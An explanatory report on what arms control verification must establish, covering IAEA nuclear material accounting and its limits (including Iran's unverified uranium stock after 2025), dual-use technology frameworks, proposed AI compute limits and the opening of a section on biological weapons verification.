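# What must be verified: fissile material, dual-use biology, and AI compute or model weights

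## What verification has to establish, and what makes an object checkable

Arms control verification means finding out whether a state is keeping an agreement that limits a weapon or a dangerous technology. The United States and the Soviet Union began to write verification provisions into their agreements in the late 1950s. The best-known inspectorate today belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear industries around the world. States have also banned biological weapons, and in recent years researchers have begun to work out how inspectors might check limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Every such scheme needs an object of verification, meaning the thing or activity that inspectors count, measure or observe, such as a kilogram of plutonium, a fermenter in a vaccine plant or a rack of computer chips.

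### Gathering evidence and judging it

Edward Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, an article for the Arms Control Association, distinguishes monitoring from verification. Monitoring is gathering data that bear on an obligation. Verification adds a judgement, which governments make at the political level, on whether the party complies. The IAEA's usage is looser. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency in 2025 carried out nearly 3,000 "in-field verifications", collected nearly 1,000 samples, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, the tags that show whether anyone has opened a container. All of this is monitoring in Ifft's sense, and it leads to a finding only when someone compares it with what the state promised.

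Ifft adds practical reasons for keeping the two apart. Inspection teams may report an "ambiguity" and leave the word "violation" to others, which makes inspections less confrontational. A sound judgement may also need satellite images or intelligence that the team has never seen.

The judgement depends first on the treaty's wording. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* divides a verification regime into five parts: treaty language, monitoring, analysis of the data, evaluation, and the resolution of disputes. A failure in the treaty language undermines the other four. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia each agreed to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, but they never agreed on what counted as one. Each government declared its own number and neither could confirm the other's,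 although they were already inspecting each other's missiles under START, the arms reduction treaty of 1991.

Even a well-drafted treaty leaves some risk of undetected cheating. American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, meant to catch lesser violations too, because even minor cheating does political damage if it is open. The Congressional Research Service found the two standards quite similar in practice. Both require evidence early enough to be useful.

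### Declared and undeclared

Every verification regime has to check whether a state has diverted anything it declared from permitted to prohibited use, and whether it is doing prohibited or reportable work that it never declared. To detect diversion, inspectors compare the state's declaration with what they find. For undeclared activity they have no list to check, and the search area is the whole country.

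The early IAEA nuclear inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). A tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) lists three events of the 1990s that forced a change: the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, South Africa's announcement that it had built and dismantled one, and North Korea's refusal to cooperate. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

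The IAEA still reports on the two questions separately. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual statement for 2025, reports that 138 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material, and an Additional Protocol. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For the other 63, it reached this conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether any undeclared material existed. The number of states with the wider conclusion was also 75 in 2024, according to the IAEA's own figures.

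In a few countries the IAEA cannot answer even the diversion question. Some states with little or no nuclear material hold an old form of exemption, the small quantities protocol, which suspends both their duty to submit an initial report and the agency's right to inspect. The IAEA says that this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible conclusion, and Sada El-Balad reports that 11 states were still in this position in 2025. Losing access has a similar effect. CNA's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the IAEA described its lack of access to Iran's nuclear material as a "proliferation concern". The agency was describing missing evidence and did not allege a violation.

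Inspectors can sometimes prove that a state has violated an agreement, but they can hardly prove that it has complied, because they may have visited the wrong site or gone at the wrong time. Ifft accepts this but warns against pressing it too far, since a government that demands proof of a negative will never settle any compliance question. He suggests that inspectors can still support a state's defence by reporting that they investigated a particular accusation and found no evidence for it.

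### What the law provides in each domain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear powers and obliges every other member never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. Baker counts only ten states without a treaty commitment to forgo nuclear weapons: the five recognised powers and five that belong to no such treaty.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. Baker finds that, outside the nuclear field, only two major agreements since the Second World War have required verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which its parties have since abandoned.

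In late 2026 no binding international limit on AI development was in force, so the literature on AI verification concerns agreements that states might one day make. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) assume rules against data centres beyond an agreed size and training runs (the computations that produce a model) beyond an agreed scale.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

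Even when two states would both gain from a limit, they seldom grant inspectors the access that would let them catch cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this by a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who enters a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learns its layout, the strength of its defenses and what else is kept there.

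Their model has two states. One may arm in secret. The other can respond with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own, or it can offer a deal in which it concedes more on whatever the two dispute so long as the first state does not arm. If the first state keeps its territory closed to inspectors, a workable deal exists only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

λ is the chance that one period's effort to arm succeeds, after which everyone can see the new weapons. τ is the chance that the other side notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict, and so the most the other side can offer as a reward. W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance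 of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

In a hypothetical case where λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.2, a state that cheats loses the reward with probability 0.28. If inspections raise τ to 0.9, the probability rises to 0.91, and a reward less than a third as large deters cheating equally well. But access also gives the inspecting state an advantage in a conflict. Beyond some level of access, that state does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. The inspected state can foresee this, so it refuses to grant that much access. No deal will work if deterring cheating requires more access than is safe to grant.

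In the literature on this trade-off, the detection problem is the difficulty of gathering enough information to notice a violation, and the disclosure problem is the risk that inspection reveals military or commercial secrets beyond what the agreement covers.

Coe and Vaynman support the model with three histories: Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Between the wars, France wanted inspections because nothing else would assure it that Germany remained weaker. Britain resisted them because it feared exposing weaknesses in its own forces. The limits that succeeded covered the building of large warships, which each navy could follow through ordinary espionage. The three arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but we cannot tell from three histories how much other causes contributed. Vaynman's later book,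 *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), examines one of those causes. As the New Books Network summarises it, the book finds that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leadership or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

### Distinguishability and integration

The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute the difference to two properties. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so they ask how those uses relate.

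Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one, and it governs the detection problem. Vaynman and Volpe assess it by four attributes:

- Physical properties. A battleship differs from a freighter in size, shape and building material.
- The development pathway. Some technologies need the same equipment and manufacturing methods for both purposes, while for others the two production lines diverge early.
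- Doctrine and deployment. Where and how a state bases an item can give away its purpose.
- Speed of conversion. The longer it takes to turn a civilian item into a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and it determines how serious the disclosure problem is. Its two attributes are pervasiveness, meaning the range and depth of use, and marginal cost, since a technology that is cheap per unit tends to spread. Wide use makes inspection dangerous. For example, an inspector who visits a commercial drone factory to confirm that it builds no armed models also sees the industrial base for all the country's military drones, along with the commercial drones' trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe grade military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ, as with armoured vehicles, which armies depend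 on but civilians use for little beyond secure transport.

Vaynman and Volpe applied the two measures to 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves. Some changed character over time, which gives 29 cases in all. The combinations, with examples and the number of cases in each, are these:

| | Narrow use (low integration) | Wide use (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to agreement. Satellites before 1970, long-range rockets after 1970. 2 cases | Disclosure problem, which states manage by relying on their own intelligence or restricting inspections. Warships, aircraft. 16 cases |
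| Military use hard to tell apart | Detection problem, which intrusive inspections can sometimes solve. Long-range rockets before 1970. 6 cases | Both problems at once, a "dead zone" for agreements. Satellites and spacecraft after 1970. 5 cases |

Rockets moved from the lower left of the table to the upper left. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had already located the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but the Soviet civilian and military programmes shared boosters and launch sites, so photographs could not show whether a given rocket was civilian or military. The Americans asked to inspect both civilian and military sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket were easier to tell apart. Space launchers had become larger and flew from well-known pads with extensive support buildings, while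 military missiles were in hardened silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

Vaynman and Volpe explain this success with a 1971 American intelligence estimate, which attributes the new clarity to physical differences between the rockets and to their separate development. Better satellite cameras, the usual explanation, no doubt helped, but in 1964 the Americans had no visible difference to photograph.

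Limits on satellites became harder to verify over time. In the 1960s military and scientific spacecraft looked different from each other and did few things, and in 1966 American analysts judged that a programme to put bombs in orbit would be extremely difficult to conceal. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore banned such weapons in orbit without providing for inspections of satellites. During the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Armed forces and businesses came to depend on satellites at about the same time. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration said that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that the inspections that might help would disclose too much.

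The collapse of superpower relations after 1979, which some historians blame for the failure of the anti-satellite talks, probably does not fully explain it. The talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that June the two governments had signed SALT II, which limited missiles. In 1987 they accepted intrusive inspections of intermediate-range missiles but still could not agree about satellites.

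Vaynman and Volpe's framework has limits. They graded each technology's attributes themselves, case by case, and reduced each result to high or low. For the two mixed combinations, they expect modest prospects with one serious obstacle. Both success and failure fit that expectation, so those 22 cases are a weaker test of the theory than the other seven. They also left out components and enabling technologies, such as microprocessors, because these are not weapons in themselves. They claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder, other things being equal.

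### Physical questions and proxies

Distinguishability is how well an observer can tell the purpose of an item they have already found. Whether inspectors can find and track the item depends on simpler factors.

- Is it scarce? A hidden stock stands out only against a small and known total. When the United States negotiated START it did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had already built, and it worried that some would never enter the count.
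- Can inspectors count or weigh it? A quantity gives them something to compare with a declaration. START allowed them to choose a deployed missile at random and check the number of warheads on it.
- Does it give off a signal? Heat, radiation or a tremor in the ground lets others notice an activity from a distance, which eases the detection problem without adding to the disclosure problem. The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, relies on this to register nuclear explosions.
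- Does it pass through a few suppliers? Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, each superpower kept permanent monitors outside one missile assembly plant in the other's territory.
- Can someone copy it? A missile that leaves its base leaves an empty place behind, whereas the theft of a computer file by copying leaves the original where it was.
- Does it stay relevant? START's records of missiles keep their value for as long as both sides deploy those missiles. A limit expressed in terms of a fast-moving technology ages much sooner.

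Scarcity and countability help mainly with detecting diversion, because they make a declaration precise enough to check. Detectable signals and narrow supply chains help more with finding undeclared activity, since they can lead inspectors to unreported sites. Both kinds of check are harder when an object is easy to copy.

In most regimes, inspectors examine a proxy because they cannot check the real concern directly. Test bans are an unusual exception, since they prohibit the explosion itself, which is easy to detect. Ifft notes that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty does not forbid preparations for a test, and that evidence of preparations alone would not justify a request for inspection. Elsewhere, the thing governments fear is usually small and well guarded, or does not exist yet, and if inspectors waited for it to appear, their warning would come too late. IAEA inspectors therefore track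 uranium and plutonium instead of searching for bombs. Baker's reasons are that acquiring the material is the hardest step in making a weapon, and that the material is rare and emits radiation.

A proxy is only as good as its connection to the underlying concern, and that connection can involve several steps. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could measure the electricity that reaches a data centre, estimate from it how many arithmetic operations the chips perform, and compare the result with an agreed limit. That limit would itself be a proxy for how dangerous the resulting model is. Each step adds error. Wasil and colleagues expect such coarse measurements to reveal only large violations, and they concede that no single metric of dangerous AI development is perfect. The link between computation and danger also weakens over time because, as Baker points out, developers keep finding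 ways to reach the same capability with less computation, so the parties would have to keep revising the limit.

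## Fissile material: accounting by weight

Better designs have reduced the amount of fissile material a nuclear weapon needs, but nobody has found a way to do without it. Every weapon in the known arsenals contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, including hydrogen bombs, which need a fission explosion to set them off. A limit on these materials therefore remains meaningful as technology improves, which is unusual for a proxy.

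Nuclear weapons depend on a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom's nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. Only some isotopes (forms of an element that differ in their number of neutrons) can sustain this reaction fast enough to explode, including uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Uranium-238, which makes up more than 99% of natural uranium, cannot, because only very fast neutrons split it. The IAEA also counts uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium, as a weapon material.

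Both of the main materials are hard to make. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 for roughly every 140 of uranium-238. The two are almost identical chemically, so enrichment plants separate them by their slight difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. The IAEA calls uranium highly enriched once it contains 20% uranium-235, and weapons typically use about 90%. Most of the separation work comes early. At 20%, only four atoms of uranium-238 remain for each atom of uranium-235, and at 60%, fewer than one. Plutonium exists in nature only in traces. Reactors produce it by exposing uranium-238 to neutrons, and a reprocessing plant must then dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel to extract it.

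Inspectors can identify fissile material by its radiation. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and plutonium also emits neutrons, so a detector can identify the contents of a sealed container from outside. A laboratory can analyse a small sample for greater precision. However, the radiation from highly enriched uranium is weak, and a modest amount of shielding hides it. Detectors are therefore useful for checking material that inspectors can get close to, but of little use for searching a country.

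### From declaration to material balance

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must keep accounts of all its nuclear material in peaceful use, report them to the IAEA, and describe the design of each facility. Inspectors compare the design with the building and list the equipment the plant cannot run without. The full procedures begin when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so they do not cover ore or mining.

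The operator then divides the plant into material balance areas. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines these as areas where the quantity of nuclear material can be determined for every transfer in or out, and for the contents when necessary. An area may be a whole reactor or one part of a factory. To limit the disclosure problem, the state can ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive process step, so that inspectors can verify what enters and leaves without seeing the step itself.

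At intervals, usually once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring everything in the area. Comparing it with the books gives the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything that came in or was produced, Y is everything that left or was consumed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose an area begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 540 kg. According to the books, it should hold 550 kg, so the MUF is 10 kg.

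The significance of 10 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) depends on the kind of plant. At most reactors the material consists of fuel assemblies that inspectors can count, so the MUF should be zero. Any other figure points to an accounting mistake or missing material. At a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, the accounts never balance exactly, because measurements vary and some material clings to pipes and filters, where operators can only estimate it. Some of this residue comes out only when workers dismantle the plant. The MUF can even be negative, an apparent gain of material.

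IAEA inspectors check the operator's figures by comparing the plant's records with the state's reports, weighing and analysing a sample of the items, and testing the operator's instruments. The agency also matches each shipment reported by one area or state with the receipt reported by another, so a state that invented a shipment to hide a removal would also need a matching false receipt elsewhere.

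### How much, and how soon

Inspectors need to know how large a loss they are looking for, so the IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This amount allows for unavoidable losses in processing and manufacture.

Inspectors also need to know how quickly they must detect missing material. The IAEA starts from conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume that the state already has the secret workshops it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested every other component. They exclude the time to transport the material and assemble the device.

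The IAEA used these estimates to derive timeliness goals, which set how often inspectors should check each kind of material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) lists the goals from an earlier edition of the glossary. The significant quantities and conversion times below are from the 2022 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
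|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in fresh compounds or mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, including natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

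The goals apply until the agency concludes that a state has no undeclared material. The agency may then accept longer intervals.

A state could take a significant quantity all at once, which the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, or in small amounts over a year, which it calls protracted diversion. Frequent visits mainly guard against abrupt diversion, while protracted diversion has to be detected from the annual balance.

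### Why weighing is not enough

At a large reprocessing plant, the annual balance is too coarse to reveal such a loss. Cochran describes a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, and notes that some commercial plants are ten times larger. A plant of that size separates about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant, expressed as a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results scatter around the true value. For this plant it comes to:

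0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg = 10 significant quantities

Material unaccounted for (MUF) of 10 kg is more than enough for a bomb, but it is only an eighth of one standard deviation, so measurement error alone could easily produce it.

Suppose the inspectors investigate only when the MUF exceeds a threshold that error alone would exceed in one year out of 20. If errors are normally distributed, that threshold is about 132 kg. Diverting 8 kg over the year would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. For a 95% chance of an alarm, someone would have to remove about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

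A uniform 1% measurement error is very good by industrial standards, but the error grows with the size of the plant, while the amount needed for a bomb does not. At Cochran's pilot plant, a 1% error is 8 kg, or one significant quantity.

Operators can close the balance more often, a practice called near-real-time accountancy. In the large plant, one month's throughput is about 667 kg, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg. With the same alarm rule, a sudden removal of 8 kg would trigger an alarm about one time in three. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the error in estimating what is still inside the pipes and tanks. A theft of two-thirds of a kilogram a month would still be nearly undetectable in any one balance. Adding up the months helps only to the extent that errors cancel out, and a recurring error, such as one from a badly calibrated tank, does not.

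Cochran concluded that a state with a large declared reprocessing plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection, unless someone informed on it. The arithmetic supports this conclusion if inspectors rely only on weighing. But anyone who takes the plutonium also has to get it out of the building, and inspectors have other ways to detect that.

### Seals, cameras and swipe samples

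Inspectors can rely on the last measurement of a container's contents while its seal is intact. Reactors now often run for 18 months without refuelling, so in some years the core is closed during the annual inventory. Inspectors then rely on the seal and check the fuel when the operator next opens the core. Between visits, cameras monitor places where material could be moved. The agency calls the resulting continuous record "continuity of knowledge".

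In a reprocessing plant these measures provide an independent chance of detecting the removal, at a door, in an altered pipe or on a tank that should not have been in use, but they do not reduce the 80 kg. Nobody can calculate the chance of detection as precisely as the error in a balance, and the IAEA accepts that the deterrent effect of safeguards is essentially impossible to quantify.

A state can also try to defeat the measures. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes tampering with seals and cameras, falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, and borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection. Inspectors can guard against borrowing by arriving at short notice, and against dummy fuel by measuring the radiation from fuel assemblies as well as counting them.

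Environmental sampling has changed the inspection of enrichment plants most. Inspectors wipe surfaces, and laboratories analyse the particles on the wipes. A plant licensed to make low-enriched reactor fuel can hardly avoid releasing particles of whatever it makes, so a particle of highly enriched uranium needs an explanation. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller, who judged that since 1995 sampling had dramatically improved confidence that the IAEA would detect secret production of highly enriched uranium at declared plants.

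Miller also identified a gap, at least as of 2005. Swipes show how far a plant has enriched uranium but not how much enriched uranium it has made. An operator could understate the plant's capacity, feed in undeclared uranium after the inspectors left, and produce extra low-enriched uranium. A hidden plant that started from this material instead of natural uranium could be much smaller.

### Iraq and the search for undeclared material

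The methods so far apply to places that the state has told the IAEA about. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council imposed inspections with wider powers on Iraq, and the inspectors discovered that it had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

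Nothing in the accounts for the declared material had indicated this. A material balance can show whether an account is correct but not whether it is complete. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme, 93+2, to verify both. It made some of the changes under its existing powers. Others needed new legal authority and became the Additional Protocol, whose model text the agency's board approved in 1997.

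Besides its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol reports its uranium mines, its waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and its research on enrichment or reprocessing, even if that research involves no nuclear material. It also reports exports of specialised supplies such as heavy water and very pure graphite, which some reactors need to make plutonium. Inspectors can ask for access to places beyond the declared facilities, for instance to resolve questions about the state's reports.

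To combine this information, the agency works out how a particular state could acquire a bomb's worth of material. The state might divert declared spent fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant, and make plutonium metal at an unknown site. Camera footage could reveal the diversion, swipe samples and design checks could reveal the reprocessing, and export records or satellite images could reveal the hidden site. If the agency misses one step, it may still detect another.

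Hidden plants remain the hardest part of the problem, however, because some could be small. Miller estimated that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year might occupy about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts of power. Centrifuges run under vacuum, so air leaks in and very little uranium leaks out, which makes sampling from a distance unpromising. Cochran also cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, which estimated that a state could start a crude reprocessing plant four to six months after construction began and have its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later.

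The Additional Protocol improves the odds of detection by giving inspectors more information to compare, but it does not let them search a country at will.

### Are the thresholds too generous?

Cochran, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are technically indefensible and should be cut to about an eighth of their current size. The council estimated that a bomb builder with low technical capability would need 6 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton explosion, about as large as the Nagasaki explosion, and that a highly capable one would need 3 kg. For a one-kiloton explosion, the estimates were 3 kg and 1 kg. The United States Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure.

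The IAEA's significant quantity is larger than the amount of metal in a finished bomb because it allows for processing losses, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass. An advisory group proposed the values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. A state that can make a bomb from 4 kg needs only half the 8 kg significant quantity, so 8 kg is not a minimum.

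Cost is a more practical reason to keep the current figure. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, estimates that halving the figure for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often. That would be a heavy burden for an agency he describes as chronically underfunded, and the expense makes the figure politically charged among member states. The IAEA says it already had to cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024.

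A smaller threshold would also do little to improve the material balance at a large reprocessing plant, because the measurement error would stay the same. With a threshold of 4 kg, the 80 kg in the worked example would equal 20 significant quantities instead of 10. The change would matter more for fuel assemblies and sealed containers, where inspectors could check more items more often.

The timeliness goals are harder to defend. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, the conversion time is 7 to 10 days and the goal is one month, so a state could finish the weapon parts before the next scheduled check. Cochran thinks the conversion time is realistic, because he estimates that in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also says the agency inspects less often than its own goals require, because its resources are limited and member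 states resist.

In the agency's favour, the conversion times apply to a state that has prepared everything else in advance, and inspectors might notice those preparations. The IAEA also aims to deter diversion through the risk of early detection, which exists on any day an inspector might come. Since Cochran wrote, the agency has moved towards inspection plans based on each state's facilities and record, and relies less on uniform rules for each type of plant.

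Cochran also objects that even a warning within a week would leave too little time for the agency's staff to report to its board, for the board to go to the Security Council, and for diplomats to stop the state. If he is right, no inspection schedule is adequate for a country that holds separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium and has made the other preparations. The remedy would be to limit who may hold such material.

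### Iran since June 2025

Iran had declared its stock of highly enriched uranium, and before June 2025 inspectors visited its facilities almost every day. But they had already lost some of their wider access when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol on 23 February 2021 (IAEA, 2025). Iran also stopped following a rule that requires a state to tell the IAEA about a new facility as soon as it decides to build one.

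Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA halted its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety, according to the Persian text of a later agency report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in 2026. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA (2025) told its board that it had written to Tehran on 30 July to say that verification of the highly enriched uranium was overdue, citing its goal of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity within one month.

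An agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 allowed some inspections at undamaged sites, but Iran declared it void that November. A second war began in February 2026. The IAEA reported again on 13 November 2026, 17 months after the first attacks. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), inspectors could not verify the condition or location of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or the whereabouts of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. The agency wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion".

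The smaller stock matters more because Iran had enriched it to as much as 60%. It contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports a similar estimate from Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, who told the Associated Press that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. On Cochran's much smaller threshold, the same uranium would be more than 80 significant quantities.

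Inspectors at a reprocessing plant have every term of the balance equation, though with some error, while for Iran's stock they have no ending inventory and their last book figure dates from June 2025. Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to send the agency a special report on the location and state of the material after an event such as an attack. By November 2026 Iran had not told the agency what had become of the material.

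Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to account for Iran's uranium as confidently as before. Some of it may be under rubble or may have leaked from damaged containers, and Iran could report part of the stock as an accidental loss. Inspectors would have to measure uranium scattered through ruins. An unexplained shortfall of a tenth of the 60% material would be enough to hide one significant quantity.

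Inspectors have also never seen a new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about it shortly before the war, and inspectors were due there on the day the bombing started. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. The only inspection that Iran allowed in the months before the report was at the Bushehr power reactor, on 12–15 September. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%, as JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) notes, so the visit did little to account for the missing stock.

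Iran's stated reasons for restricting inspections show that the disclosure problem can also affect a system with well-established rules. Iran says inspections cannot return to normal while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It has accused the United States and Israel of using the legal authority of inspections as cover for strikes. When the United States offered a $20 million reward for information about the nuclear programme, Iran warned that the offer could tempt inspectors to gather intelligence for Washington. Grossi replied that his staff would try to protect confidential information. The IAEA maintains that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September 2026 its board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, and two months later inspectors still had no access to the enriched uranium.

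### What safeguards do not cover

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the agreement does not forbid, such as fuel for submarine reactors. It must promise not to make weapons from the material and agree with the IAEA on the circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. While the fuel is at sea, the IAEA relies on that promise instead of a material balance.

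The arsenals of the nuclear-armed states are a far larger exclusion. Under voluntary agreements, each of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises offers a list of facilities, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The agency checks that material leaves those facilities only as the agreement allows. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on particular items, such as a reactor that another country supplied. Under these agreements, the IAEA does not measure how much plutonium or highly enriched uranium a state has in its weapons.

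Safeguards are also weak on the parts of a bomb programme that need no nuclear material. Engineers can test conventional explosives, develop detonators and simulate an explosion on a computer without using any uranium. The Additional Protocol extends reporting to some research, but its definition covers the production and processing of nuclear material and does not mention weapon design. The IAEA encountered this limit in Iran, where it concluded that the state had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, but that only some of the activities had used undeclared nuclear material. The agency allows for such work in its conversion times by assuming that a state has already finished it, which leaves acquiring the metal as the only step for inspectors to detect.

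## Biology: agents, equipment and purpose

A biological weapons programme has no step comparable to acquiring fissile material for a nuclear bomb. Hospitals already diagnose and vaccine researchers already grow most of the bacteria and viruses that someone might use as weapons, and the equipment for growing them is standard in the biotechnology industry. Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), whether it is legal to hold a particular culture depends on what the owner intends to use it for.

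### The general purpose criterion

In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each party agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins (poisons that living things produce) "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

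Specialists call the rule on types and quantities the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie's *The BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) describes it as a ban on everything relevant to the convention except what a party holds for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A laboratory may lawfully keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but keeping the same strain to fill a warhead breaks the treaty. A fermenter (a tank for growing microorganisms) may make vaccine one year and be used to violate the treaty the next, without any change to the tank.

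Guthrie points out that the criterion covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet, whereas a list of banned agents would need constant revision. But inspectors cannot tell by observation alone whether an amount is justified. They also have to know what the work is for, because a vaccine factory can justify far more than a university department.

Defensive research is the hardest case, because scientists defending against a weapon may need to study something close to it. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed germ bomblet, without a live agent, and had assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to see whether others could do so. The government called the work defensive and lawful. Critics replied that the ban on weapons and means of delivery, unlike the ban on agents, has no exception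 for protective purposes. Both sides accepted the same facts, so an inspection would not have settled the dispute.

### Why a material balance fails

Nuclear accounting works because the quantity of uranium or plutonium in a plant changes only in ways that an operator can measure or calculate. Reactors make plutonium, but the operator can estimate how much from the energy released. Every term in the material balance equation is therefore a mass, and the result is as accurate as the measurements.

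Living organisms multiply and die, and a culture may hold many times more bacteria in the evening than it did in the morning. Inspectors therefore can infer almost nothing about next week's stock from today's inventory. If someone takes a sample, the rest of the culture can grow back, leaving no lasting shortfall in the records. Even with accurate measurements, inspectors could not calculate a material balance.

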